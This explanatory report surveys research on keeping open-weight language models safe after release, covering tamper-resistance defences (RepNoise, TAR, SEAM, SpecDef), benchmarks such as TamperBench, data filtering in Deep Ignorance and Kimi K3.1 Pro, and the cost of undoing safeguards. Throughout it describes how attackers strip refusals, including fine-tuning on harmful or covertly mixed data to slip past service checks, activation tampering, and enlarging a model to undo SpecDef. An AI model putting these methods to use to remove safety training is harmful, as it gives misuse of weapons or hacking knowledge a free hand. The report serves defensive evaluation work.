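RepNoise has a mixed record, however, at stopping fine-tuning from weakening safeguards by accident. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, with and without RepNoise, on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, and GPT-4 rated how harmful the models' answers were from 1 to 5. The unprotected model went from 1.02 to 1.68, and the RepNoise model did slightly worse, going from 1.16 to 2.13. When the researchers instead trained both models on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, the RepNoise model did better than the unprotected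 one, scoring 3.4 against 4.2. Rosati and colleagues count both results as successful defences, which seems generous for a score of 3.4 out of 5.

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, narrowed their claim between the preprint and the paper published in 2025. The preprint's abstract said that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but the published abstract says hundreds. The preprint also called tamper resistance a tractable problem, whereas the published abstract says only that progress is possible. The full published paper gives 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker, down from 1,000 to 5,000 in the preprint.

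The published tests cover 26 attacks and average over several random seeds. After these attacks, TAR's biology score was 35.2%, a little worse than in the preprint, compared with 64.9% for RMU. So TAR made typical attacks of this length much less effective than they were against earlier unlearning methods. But the averages don't show the worst run, and the developers' current claims don't cover a deployer who trains for more than a few hundred steps.

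## Tests across many models in 2026 and a proof about slowing fine-tuning

The teams that built RepNoise and TAR each chose their own attacks, test questions and stopping point, as did most teams that later proposed safeguards, so their results are hard to compare. Developers of open models have published little that would help. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported attacking it with fine-tuning before release. In 2026, two research groups published common tests for many models, and a third proved a limit on what a large class of safeguards can achieve.

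### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence, such as TAR or circuit breakers. The team used the weights those researchers had released, so errors in recreating the defences can't explain a poor result.

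Hossain and colleagues tested the models against nine kinds of tampering. Two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent accidental loss of safeguards. Three trained the model openly on harmful material, and three more hid a little harmful material among harmless examples to get past the checks on companies' fine-tuning services. The last altered the model's activations while it was running, without changing the weights. The researchers tried 40 variations of each kind of tampering on each model, much as a patient attacker would.

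The team scored safety and usefulness together. StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, scores each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply specifically and convincingly. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The team discarded any attempt that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%, then reported the most harmful of the rest. Without that rule, an attack can look successful even if the resulting model complies with every request but has lost its knowledge. When the team searched for harmfulness alone, the MMLU-Pro score of one defended model, Llama-3-8B-ReFAT, fell from 40% to zero.

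Every model failed against at least one attack. In the February version of the study, the worst attack on each model raised its harmfulness above 0.68, and above 0.77 for every model with more than a billion weights. In a revised version from June, the worst attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 for every model. The covert attacks, which used a small amount of harmful data, were typically the most damaging.

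The defences differed more in their averages than in their worst cases. In February the best was Triplet, which extends circuit breakers by training the model to keep its activations for harmful and harmless text apart. It lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks by 0.25, from 0.77 for the undefended Llama, and kept nearly all of the model's ability, but its worst case was only 0.01 better. The average matters when an attacker has to try several attacks to find one that works, but much less once somebody has published which one does.

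That advantage disappeared in the June version, which lists the method as CRL and reports no gain against malicious attacks on its main measure. On an alternative scoring model, CRL averaged 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR did better on safety, lowering the worst case by 0.21 in the February version and 0.12 in the June version. But in the June version it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap arose because TAR tended to write out an answer when the test required a letter. After a language model regraded the answers to allow for this, TAR still scored only 24%.

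Ordinary fine-tuning also tended to weaken safeguards, though more in some models than in others. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the Llama models of the same size. A company that only wants to avoid weakening safeguards by accident could reasonably consider this when choosing a model, although the study tested few models of each kind.

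TamperBench tested only models that are small by current standards, measured their ability on only 140 questions, and covered safeguards that make a model refuse but not ones that remove knowledge. Larger or more varied attack datasets might have done more damage. These limits don't undo the failures the team found. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the study, says that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model stays safe. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla adds in the same article that open-weight models remain essential for research and accountability.

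### Measuring throughout an attack

Testing a model only before and after an attack can miss how long its safeguard lasted. Suppose one model's safeguard fails at training step 50 and another's at step 400, and both models are equally harmful at step 500. A test at step 500 would rate them the same, although the attacker needed eight times as much training to break the second safeguard.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore stop every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and measure the model again. Safety $S(t)$ is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong at step $t$, and capability $C(t)$ is its average score on three general tests. They multiply the two and combine the results over the whole attack:

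$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

(The paper leaves out the factor $1/T$, but its published scores are evidently averages.) Multiplying the two rates prevents a model from making up for uselessness with safety. A model that gets 70% of the dangerous questions wrong and half of the ordinary ones right scores 0.35, while one that gets everything wrong scores zero.

Of the eleven models tested, the best with an added defence was a Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand disturbances to its activations. It scored 0.321, while the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. With 100 questions per test, a difference that small could easily be chance. Representation rerouting scored 0.297, and TAR came last with 0.145.

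TAR's average safety score was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that scores this low has probably stopped giving usable answers, which fits the garbled text that Qi and colleagues saw.

A model can do well on the combined score either because it resists attack or because it had little knowledge of dangerous biology to begin with, so the score is more informative for comparing versions of the same model than for ranking different ones. The top two places went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and the small Qwen3 1.7B, neither of which has a special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully made training data might explain its result.

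### Safeguards meant to ruin the model

Some researchers have tried to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training a model to adapt easily to its intended uses but poorly to harmful ones, which would raise the computing power, data and skill an attacker needs. Later versions of this idea aim to wreck the model's general abilities if anyone trains it on harmful material.

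Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a method called SEAM that does this by setting two kinds of learning against each other. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the model's error fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient for harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient for ordinary ones. One step of harmful fine-tuning, of size $\eta$, changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$, and the model's error on ordinary text changes by about

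$$-\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is negative, and the model becomes more harmful without getting worse at other tasks. SEAM trains the model before release until the gradients point in opposing directions. The number is then positive, and every step towards harmful answers damages the model's other abilities. SEAM also raises the model's initial error on harmful answers, so an attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

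Wang and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models and report that light attacks left them mostly harmless, while heavy ones made them unusable. *CTRAP* (2025) reports similar results for a related design on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. The model's harmfulness score stayed low but rose about fourfold as the number of harmful examples went from 100 to 500.

SEAM's formula describes only small steps near the released weights. After a long attack, the weights are outside that region, where the two gradients are not guaranteed to oppose each other. The word "self-destructive" is also a little misleading, because the attacker ruins only a copy and can start again from the original file.

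TamperBench is a suitable test for such safeguards because it counts only attacks that leave the model useful. The June version included one of these safeguards, SDD, which is meant to make a model's answers worse as harmful fine-tuning proceeds. On the two models tested, its results were within 0.04 of those with no defence. This is not encouraging, though SDD is only one of several methods and SEAM might do better.

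*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, found that three open models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard, could be made to comply with harmful requests without any fine-tuning. A test that covers only fine-tuning can therefore miss easier ways around a safeguard.

### Why a sharply curved loss slows training

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used theory to study what could make fine-tuning slow, whatever method a developer uses. Domenic Rosati also led the earlier work on RepNoise.

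Training is often compared to walking downhill, where the position is the model's weights, the height is the loss, and the walker can feel only the slope underfoot. Curvature is how quickly that slope changes from place to place. On a broad, gentle hillside it changes slowly, so the walker can take long strides. In a narrow ravine it changes quickly, and a long stride down one wall lands high on the other. If the strides are too long, the walker climbs with each one. Short strides avoid this, but they make the walk along the ravine's gently sloping floor very slow.

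Let $L$ be the largest curvature that training can meet, $D$ the distance from the starting weights to weights where the ground is level, and $\epsilon$ the slope at which the attacker is satisfied. With steps of size $1/L$, the number of steps $k$ needed is

$$k \ge \frac{(L D)^2}{\epsilon^2}.$$

With $D = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, the right-hand side is $4/0.01$, or 400 steps. If a developer can raise $L$ to 20, it becomes 40,000, a hundred times as many steps for ten times the curvature.

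The bound gives a number of steps that is always enough, but a lucky attacker may need fewer. The paper also gives a bound for a faster kind of training on smoothly bowl-shaped losses, where the number of steps grows roughly with the square root of the curvature. More curvature means slower training in both cases, but in the second, ten times the curvature requires only about three times as many steps.

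The formula suggests that a developer could increase the curvature, $L$, or the distance, $D$. Rosati and colleagues think distance is a poor choice, because a model that has already learned a subject starts close to weights that are good at it, and earlier attempts to push it further away didn't work. They also consider steering the attacker's training into a hollow in the loss landscape meant to trap it. Such hollows seem to be rare in large networks and are very hard to find, and some kinds of training can climb out of them anyway, which leaves curvature as the remaining option.

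### How long earlier defences held

Before testing their own idea, the team measured how well ten existing defences work. They trained each protected model on dangerous biology until it scored over 60% on the WMDP biology questions. They used five settings, from slow, cautious training to fast training, with three runs at each.

| Model | Score before the attack | Average steps to pass 60%, slowest setting | Average steps at the four faster settings |
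|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 10 to 30 |
| Representation rerouting | 25.1% | 300 | 23 to 33 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached after 510 | 23 to 40 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not reached after 510 | 30 to 40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached after 510 | 66 to 126 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | Not reached after 510 | 50 to 223 |

TAR slows an attacker down, but not by much. At four of the five settings tested, it held for between 66 and 126 steps, three to seven times as long as the unprotected model at the same settings. At the slowest setting, the model still scored only 30.7% after 510 steps. A team that tested only that setting might have overestimated TAR's protection, because attackers choose their own settings.

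GradDiff, a simpler method that raises the model's error on dangerous text while preserving its performance on harmless text, did about as well as TAR. Its average of 223 steps comes from runs that varied enormously, and its other three averages were between 50 and 90. A model trained on little dangerous biology resisted fine-tuning longer than most of these models at the fastest setting, though it was built from a different base model.

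These numbers are much lower than the ones designers have reported. According to Hossain and colleagues, designers often claim that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for keeping unlearned abilities from returning last several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Rosati and colleagues found that defences lasted fewer steps than that at most settings, partly because they tried several training speeds. Their unprotected model also started with a much lower score than TAR's designers measured for a similar Llama, so the scores in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

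### SpecDef

The team's own defence, SpecDef, changes a few of the model's layers so that its answers stay the same but its loss becomes far more sharply curved. Fine-tuning steps of the usual size then make the model collapse, and steps small enough to avoid this are too small to have any useful effect. Applying the change to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight version of gpt-oss took less than 15 seconds.

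At high enough strength, the defense worked at every training speed the team tried. Attempts to restore the biology knowledge of a protected Llama-3.1-8B ruined the model within about ten steps. The team counts a model as ruined when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has doubled. Three training methods designed to cope with sharp curvature also failed at high strengths. Before any attack, the protected model's scores on general tests were within a point of the original's.

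However, using SpecDef at the wrong strength can be worse than not using it. On gpt-oss, an attack at one setting took 580 steps without SpecDef but only about 16 with a weak version of it, although at least one run ruined the model. Sharper curvature also makes the slope steeper, so each step makes more progress if it doesn't overshoot. A developer would have to test the chosen strength on each model before release.

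### The limit on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues then proved that neither SpecDef nor any other defence of its type can provide security. An attacker who understands how the developer slowed training can restore its speed, and the resources needed grow only linearly with the size of the model.

The proof depends on a number $M$, the most that any layer's weights can stretch the numbers passing through them. A developer who wants extreme curvature has to make $M$ very large. The theorem says that an attacker willing to train a model about $k$ times the size can bring it down to

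$$M^{1/k}.$$

If $M$ is a million, doubling the size reduces it to a thousand, and tripling reduces it to a hundred. The developer can always choose a larger $M$, but multiplying it by a thousand adds only modestly to the attacker's costs.

The researchers tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. Without protection, its refusals disappeared within 10 training steps. They then protected every layer at three strengths, each ten times the last, and undoing the protection required a model roughly 4, 6 and 10 times as large. At the highest strength, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a good gaming computer can handle. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers had only enough computing power to demonstrate the attack on one protected layer.

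A tenfold increase in size would bring a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to about 1.4 terabytes for the weights alone. That would stop most hobbyists, but a government or a well-funded company could afford the hardware. Protecting every layer also burdens honest users, because it more than doubled the size of SmolLM2 before anyone attacked it.

### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded, as text and images are in practice. It also assumes that the parts of the network between the weights, such as the simple functions that switch units on and off, can't amplify numbers without limit. Under those conditions, unlimited curvature can come only from the weights, so the attacker knows to look for its source there. The basic result covers a plain stack of layers, and it extends to the designs used in current language models under further technical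 conditions.

The theorem's formal definition covers defences that slow down training on every kind of data, whereas RepNoise, TAR and SEAM try to obstruct only harmful training. Rosati and colleagues argue that any method that works by making harmful training take longer is open to the same attack, and their test results don't contradict this. But they haven't fully proved it for selective defences, which may not rely on extreme curvature.

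The theorem doesn't cover safeguards that don't depend on slowing training, such as the hardware attestation and forms of encryption that the paper mentions. The paper also suggests that combining defences might make the attack more expensive, though that would still deter only people with limited skill or money. It excludes attackers who could afford to train a dangerous model from scratch, since no change to the released weights would stop them.

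Rosati and colleagues still see a use for these methods because they separate safety from security, much as Qi and colleagues do. A firm that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own records won't enlarge the model or study the proof, so even a barrier that an expert can remove could keep the firm from accidentally erasing the model's refusals. The same barrier might stop a model from learning bad behavior that its training accidentally rewards.

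SpecDef isn't yet a good way to prevent such accidents, because it also blocks harmless fine-tuning. It would protect the firm's chatbot by preventing the firm from training it at all, so it fails the trainability condition that Rosati's earlier team set for RepNoise. The researchers hope that later versions can limit the effect to particular kinds of data. Until then, SpecDef suits developers who want people to run a model exactly as released, though most people download models for other reasons.

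## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

RepNoise, TAR and SpecDef all start from a model that has already learned dangerous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Anyone can still fine-tune such a model, but an attacker who wants help with a pathogen has to supply the missing virology, which ten examples of an obedient assistant don't contain. The theorem on slowing fine-tuning doesn't seem to apply, because the developer hasn't added any curvature that an attacker could remove.

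The main disadvantage of filtering the data is that a developer has to do it before the most expensive part of training, whereas they can add refusal training or unlearning to a finished model fairly cheaply. If the filter misses something important, fixing the mistake may mean training the model again.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wanted models with little of the knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test, and they used WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers on those subjects as examples of what to filter out. The full filter had three steps.

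1. Llama 3.3 70B read about 15,000 of the papers and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. After some pruning, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the others and decided which to remove.

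The "strong" filter skipped the third step and removed every document that the search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5%. In one test, the list of search terms caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The team preferred to remove too much. Even the most elaborate version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation that training required.

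Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about five days on 128 GPUs. The filtered models had the same design and amount of training text as the unfiltered one, so differences between them should come mostly from the filter.

| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
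| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests. In the second, the researchers present each answer separately and measure the probability the model assigns to it. O'Brien and colleagues added this version because models can use shortcuts to score well above chance on the ordinary test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions, and one large model got about 55% right without being given the questions. For the multiple-choice row, the team therefore kept only 868 questions that were harder to guess.

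Filtering hardly reduced the model's ordinary abilities, whereas TAR left Llama barely able to do school mathematics. But the filtered model scored only about eight points lower than the unfiltered one on the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. The unfiltered model didn't know much advanced biology, since the team stopped training it soon after it passed 50% on the original test. Filtering would keep more dangerous knowledge out of a stronger model, but such a model might also be better at working out the missing parts from what remains.

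### Ten thousand steps of biology papers

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model circuit breakers, which turn harmful activations away from their usual direction. They tried this with and without latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute to apply and had done badly in other researchers' tests. Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breakers suppressed the dangerous knowledge about equally well.

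The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 biology papers, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they compared. The filtered models resisted throughout, which the team describes as a more than tenfold improvement over the defences added after training. The published curves average four attacks, two of which changed all the weights, so they don't show the worst run, which Qi and colleagues recommend reporting.

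In a second test, the models were trained on harmless text from Wikipedia. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This is the best evidence that the two safeguards differ in kind. Training on unrelated articles can weaken a safeguard that blocks knowledge the model already has, but it can't give a filtered model the virology it never learned.

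Tampering worked better when the researchers disturbed the filtered models' activations directly. Multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but scores with the answer options hidden did not. The researchers suspect that the disturbance helped the models pick likely-looking options without giving them any knowledge. Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made this attack less effective.

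The team also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with subtle or obvious errors, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This didn't help much, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists careful selection of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open models. The institute's staff helped run the experiments, so its endorsement is not independent. The paper also cites similar work by Anthropic, which likewise reduced harmful abilities while keeping useful ones. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have also reported filtering some of their data, but have published few details of what they removed or how well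 the filtering worked.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers. They asked each one closed-book, giving the model only the question, and open-book, also giving it the summary that contained the answer.

The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they had kept the general ability that makes them useful, which is to read a scientific text and answer questions about it. Models with circuit breakers often failed even when the text contained the answer, because that method interferes with how a model processes the subject. Combining the two methods therefore worked in more cases than either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned it and then supplied the text.

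How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the dangerous information doesn't need a model to look it up for them. That is true of a single fact, but a model can also explain a difficult paper or combine several papers, and a beginner might value that help more than the facts. The open-book test doesn't measure this kind of help, because it used short summaries and questions that a non-expert could easily answer from them.

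A company that hosts a closed model could use the same property. It could train the model without dangerous biology and then connect it to a database for approved researchers only. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, since the deployer decides what goes into the prompt.

### A filtered model that passed after 126 steps

The February 2026 comparison by Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, and their result looks much worse. The model started at 40.8% on the WMDP biology questions. It passed their 60% target after an average of about 126 steps at the faster of two training speeds, but at the slower speed it had reached only 47.6% when the attack ended after 510 steps.

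A safeguard resisted 10,000 training steps in one study and 126 in another, but the two teams trained the model on different data, so the second result isn't necessarily a failed replication.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 24,453 scientific papers | 1,020 questions from the WMDP biology test |
| Longest attack | About 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
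| Test afterwards | Questions screened for easy guesses, and a version with hidden options | 255 other questions from the original test |

The difference probably comes from the training material. Training speed doesn't explain it, because the speed O'Brien and colleagues used was between the other two. Each of the 126 steps used six questions, so the model was trained on about 750 of the full set of 1,020. Those questions had the same format and subjects as the test. A model could improve by learning biology from them, but also by learning what correct WMDP answers tend to look like.

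The size of the improvement suggests that the second kind of learning played a large part. The unfiltered version of this model scored a little over 50% on the original test, so the attacked model finished about ten points above what it would probably have scored without filtering. A few hundred questions are unlikely to have taught the model all the missing biology and more. Its starting score of 40.8% was also below the 46% it could have got by always picking the longest answer, so it had plenty of room to improve through shortcuts alone.

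The two results are therefore compatible. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on many papers restored little of the missing knowledge, while Rosati and colleagues found that training on the exam quickly raised the exam score. To find out how much biology the model learned from the second attack, someone would have to repeat the attack and then test the model on the screened questions or with the answer options hidden.

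This explanation doesn't fully justify the claim of 10,000 steps, which describes resistance to training on only one collection of texts. Attackers choose their own material, and short questions with correct answers may teach a model faster than papers written for specialists.

Filtering still did better than the other earlier defences in this comparison. At the faster speed, the filtered model lasted nearly twice as long as TAR, which came second. Some of this advantage may exist because the filtered model is weaker than Llama. The main comparison has no result for the unfiltered twin, so we can't rule this out.

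### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something similar with a much larger model and a different danger, cyberattacks. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company announced the model and promised to release the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the model's ability to carry out such attacks, as concern grew that more autonomous AI could make hacking much easier.

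*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training, although nobody was trying to teach it that. Moonshot traced the skill to computer security material in the general training text and in some of the tasks used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

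It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code an attacker had chosen. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

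The new training raised the score by 48 points. It would have raised it by 57.5 if the security material had been left in, so removing that material prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The released model fails 19% of tasks, twice the other version's 9.5%, but this will make little difference to an attacker who can choose among many flaws.

Maier calls the comparison rare and valuable, and notes that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open weights also help people who check old software for flaws. Since the test is Moonshot's own, outsiders can't check the first claim directly.

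### Why hacking is harder to filter than virology

The two filters covered different stages of training as well as different subjects. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous biology from all of a model's training data. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training, and Moonshot filtered only the later stages, so the model still had whatever K3 had learned about security from its original data. An earlier and stricter filter might have lowered the score further.

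Still, there are good reasons to expect hacking to be harder to remove than biology knowledge. WMDP's biology questions mostly test specific facts, such as which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus. These facts appear in a small share of documents, which a simple search can find by their unusual words. Very little else that a model does depends on these facts.

Much of hacking consists of skills that programmers use every day. People find security flaws by reading code closely and working out where it behaves differently from what its author intended, which is also how they fix ordinary bugs. Exploiting a flaw takes more specialised knowledge, but also patience with low-level code and repeated testing. If a developer removed every document that teaches these skills, the model couldn't program, and programming is one of the main uses of these models.

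Moonshot's test also resembles the open-book version of the biology test. The model gets the source code and a hint, so it needs to recall less and reason more. Filtered models did well under those conditions even in biology. A test of whether a model could guide someone through real laboratory work might therefore make biology filtering look weaker than WMDP does, since general scientific skills would matter more.

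Research on offensive language also supports this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic and other harmful text sometimes made a model easier to trick into bad behaviour. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking seems to lie between the two, since it requires some rare facts and a lot of ordinary skill. Their suggestion is still a hypothesis, and neither study used models as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

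An attacker may also find hacking skill easier to put back than knowledge of biological viruses. A computer can check at once whether an attempt to break into a program has worked, so a model can practise on thousands of known flaws with little help from experts. Testing an answer about a biological virus requires a laboratory.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Training steps are a poor measure for policymakers because the cost of a step depends on the model and the hardware. O'Brien and colleagues report that each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At $6 per GPU-hour, each attack would cost about $200.

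Suppose a developer wants the circumvention cost, the price of undoing a safeguard, to stay above $10,000 for three years so that defenders have time to prepare. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so the cost has to start higher than that. If costs fall by a factor of $r$ each year, the starting cost $C_0$ has to satisfy

$$C_0 \ge \$10{,}000 \times r^{3}.$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold a year, and that better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. Together, these estimates imply that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about 4.2-fold a year ($1.4 \times 3 = 4.2$).

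| Yearly fall in cost | Fall over three years | Starting cost needed | Multiple of $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (hardware only) | $1.4^3 \approx 2.7$ | About $27,000 | About 140 |
| 4.2-fold (hardware and methods) | $4.2^3 \approx 74$ | About $741,000 | About 3,700 |

By these numbers, filtering the training data for a model of this size falls far short. Even in the slower case, the safeguard would have to be more than a hundred times as expensive to undo. But every number in the calculation is open to question, and some errors may overstate the shortfall while others understate it.

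The filtered models resisted the $200 attack. Undoing the filter with those papers would cost more, but nobody knows how much. The attack by Rosati and colleagues, however, used far less computation, and if it restored real knowledge, undoing the filter could cost a few dollars.

The figure also leaves out the cost of the training material. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 making the WMDP datasets and tests, a thousand times the cost of the computation. O'Brien and colleagues think good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, especially if it had to be more dangerous than WMDP's. If they are right, data is a bigger barrier than computation. An attacker who had to spend $30,000 on experts would face a barrier above $10,000 even if computation were free. But much biological knowledge is in published papers, AI tools may make it easier to collect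 and sort those papers, and once someone has built a good dataset, others can copy it.

The faster rate of 4.2 is probably too high for an attack on an existing model. The threefold yearly gain from better methods is a reduction in the computation needed to train a new model to the same level. Someone attacking a released model has to work with its existing design and benefits only from better fine-tuning. Fine-tuning methods will improve, but there is no strong reason to expect them to improve threefold every year.

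Larger models should cost more to attack, because each step takes more computation. One simple way to write this is

$$C = \$200 \times \left(\frac{N}{6.9\text{ billion}}\right)^{k},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $k$ describes how quickly the cost grows. Maier gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If $k$ is 1, so that the cost grows in proportion to size, undoing the filter in such a model would cost about $81,000. That is enough for three years at the slower rate but not at the faster one. If $k$ is a half, the cost is only about $4,000. Lower values are plausible because large models tend to learn from fewer examples and can work out more from related knowledge. Kimi K3 also uses only some of its weights for each token, which makes each step cheaper than its size suggests. O'Brien and colleagues leave the effect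 of size to future work, so for now $k$ is a guess.

The $10,000 figure is also somewhat arbitrary. It might deter a curious student, but someone with the money and equipment to produce a pathogen would probably pay it, and someone who wants to attack companies for profit might regard it as a business expense. If one attacker pays and shares the result, others can use it without paying.

### The cost of training from scratch

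No safeguard can raise the cost of circumvention above the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch, because an attacker will train one if that is cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,600 GPU-hours to train one of their models, about 460 times as many as for an attack. At the same $6 per GPU-hour, the limit for a model of this kind is about $94,000.

That is above the $27,000 needed at the slower rate, so a much better safeguard could in principle meet the three-year target. But it is far below the $741,000 needed at the faster rate, which does apply to training a new model. At that rate, the cost of training an equivalent model would fall below $10,000 in about 19 months. With hardware progress alone, this would take nearly seven years. Even a perfect safeguard couldn't make the knowledge harder to get than it would be by training such a model.

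The ceiling on attackers' costs is much higher for the largest models, which cost many millions of dollars to train and are also the most likely to be dangerous. Developers who want filtering to deter attackers by raising their costs therefore have more reason to apply it to big models than to small ones. Filtering might still be useful in small models to keep ordinary users from coming across dangerous answers by accident.

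None of these costs matters if an attacker can download a comparable open-weight model whose developer didn't filter the data.

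## Testing a model as if its safeguards were gone

A developer who doubts that any safeguard will last can remove the model's refusals before release, measure what the stripped model can do, and use the result to decide whether to publish the weights. Refusal training and run-time probes count for almost nothing under this approach, but data filtering can still count, because removing refusals does not give a model knowledge it never learned.

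Developers have more often tested the version they planned to publish, with its refusals in place. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), for an open-weight model from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares nine open and closed models on two tests of this kind, where higher scores evidently mean safer models. All nine score between 98.0% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, which TamperBench also used, but their scores on FORTRESS Adversarial range from 36.0% to 96.0%. Neither test measures what a model could do once its refusals were gone. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that companies publish results both with and without safeguards, and says most publish only one.

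### Measuring the safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference between the two versions of a model its safety gap. The researchers, who also work at FAR.AI, knew of no test that measures this gap directly by having experts mark both versions' answers to dangerous questions. Publishing such a test could also help attackers. They therefore measured two things separately and multiplied the results.

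Compliance, $c$, is how often a model answers dangerous requests when given 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy, $a$, is its score on the harmless multiple-choice questions of WMDP. The gap is then

$$\text{gap} = a_{\text{stripped}}\,c_{\text{stripped}} - a_{\text{released}}\,c_{\text{released}}.$$

The main experiment used five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% in most of the released models to as much as 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If compliance rises from 4% to 95% in both, the gap (accuracy times the increase in compliance) is $0.55 \times 0.91$, or 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The pattern was similar for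 Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

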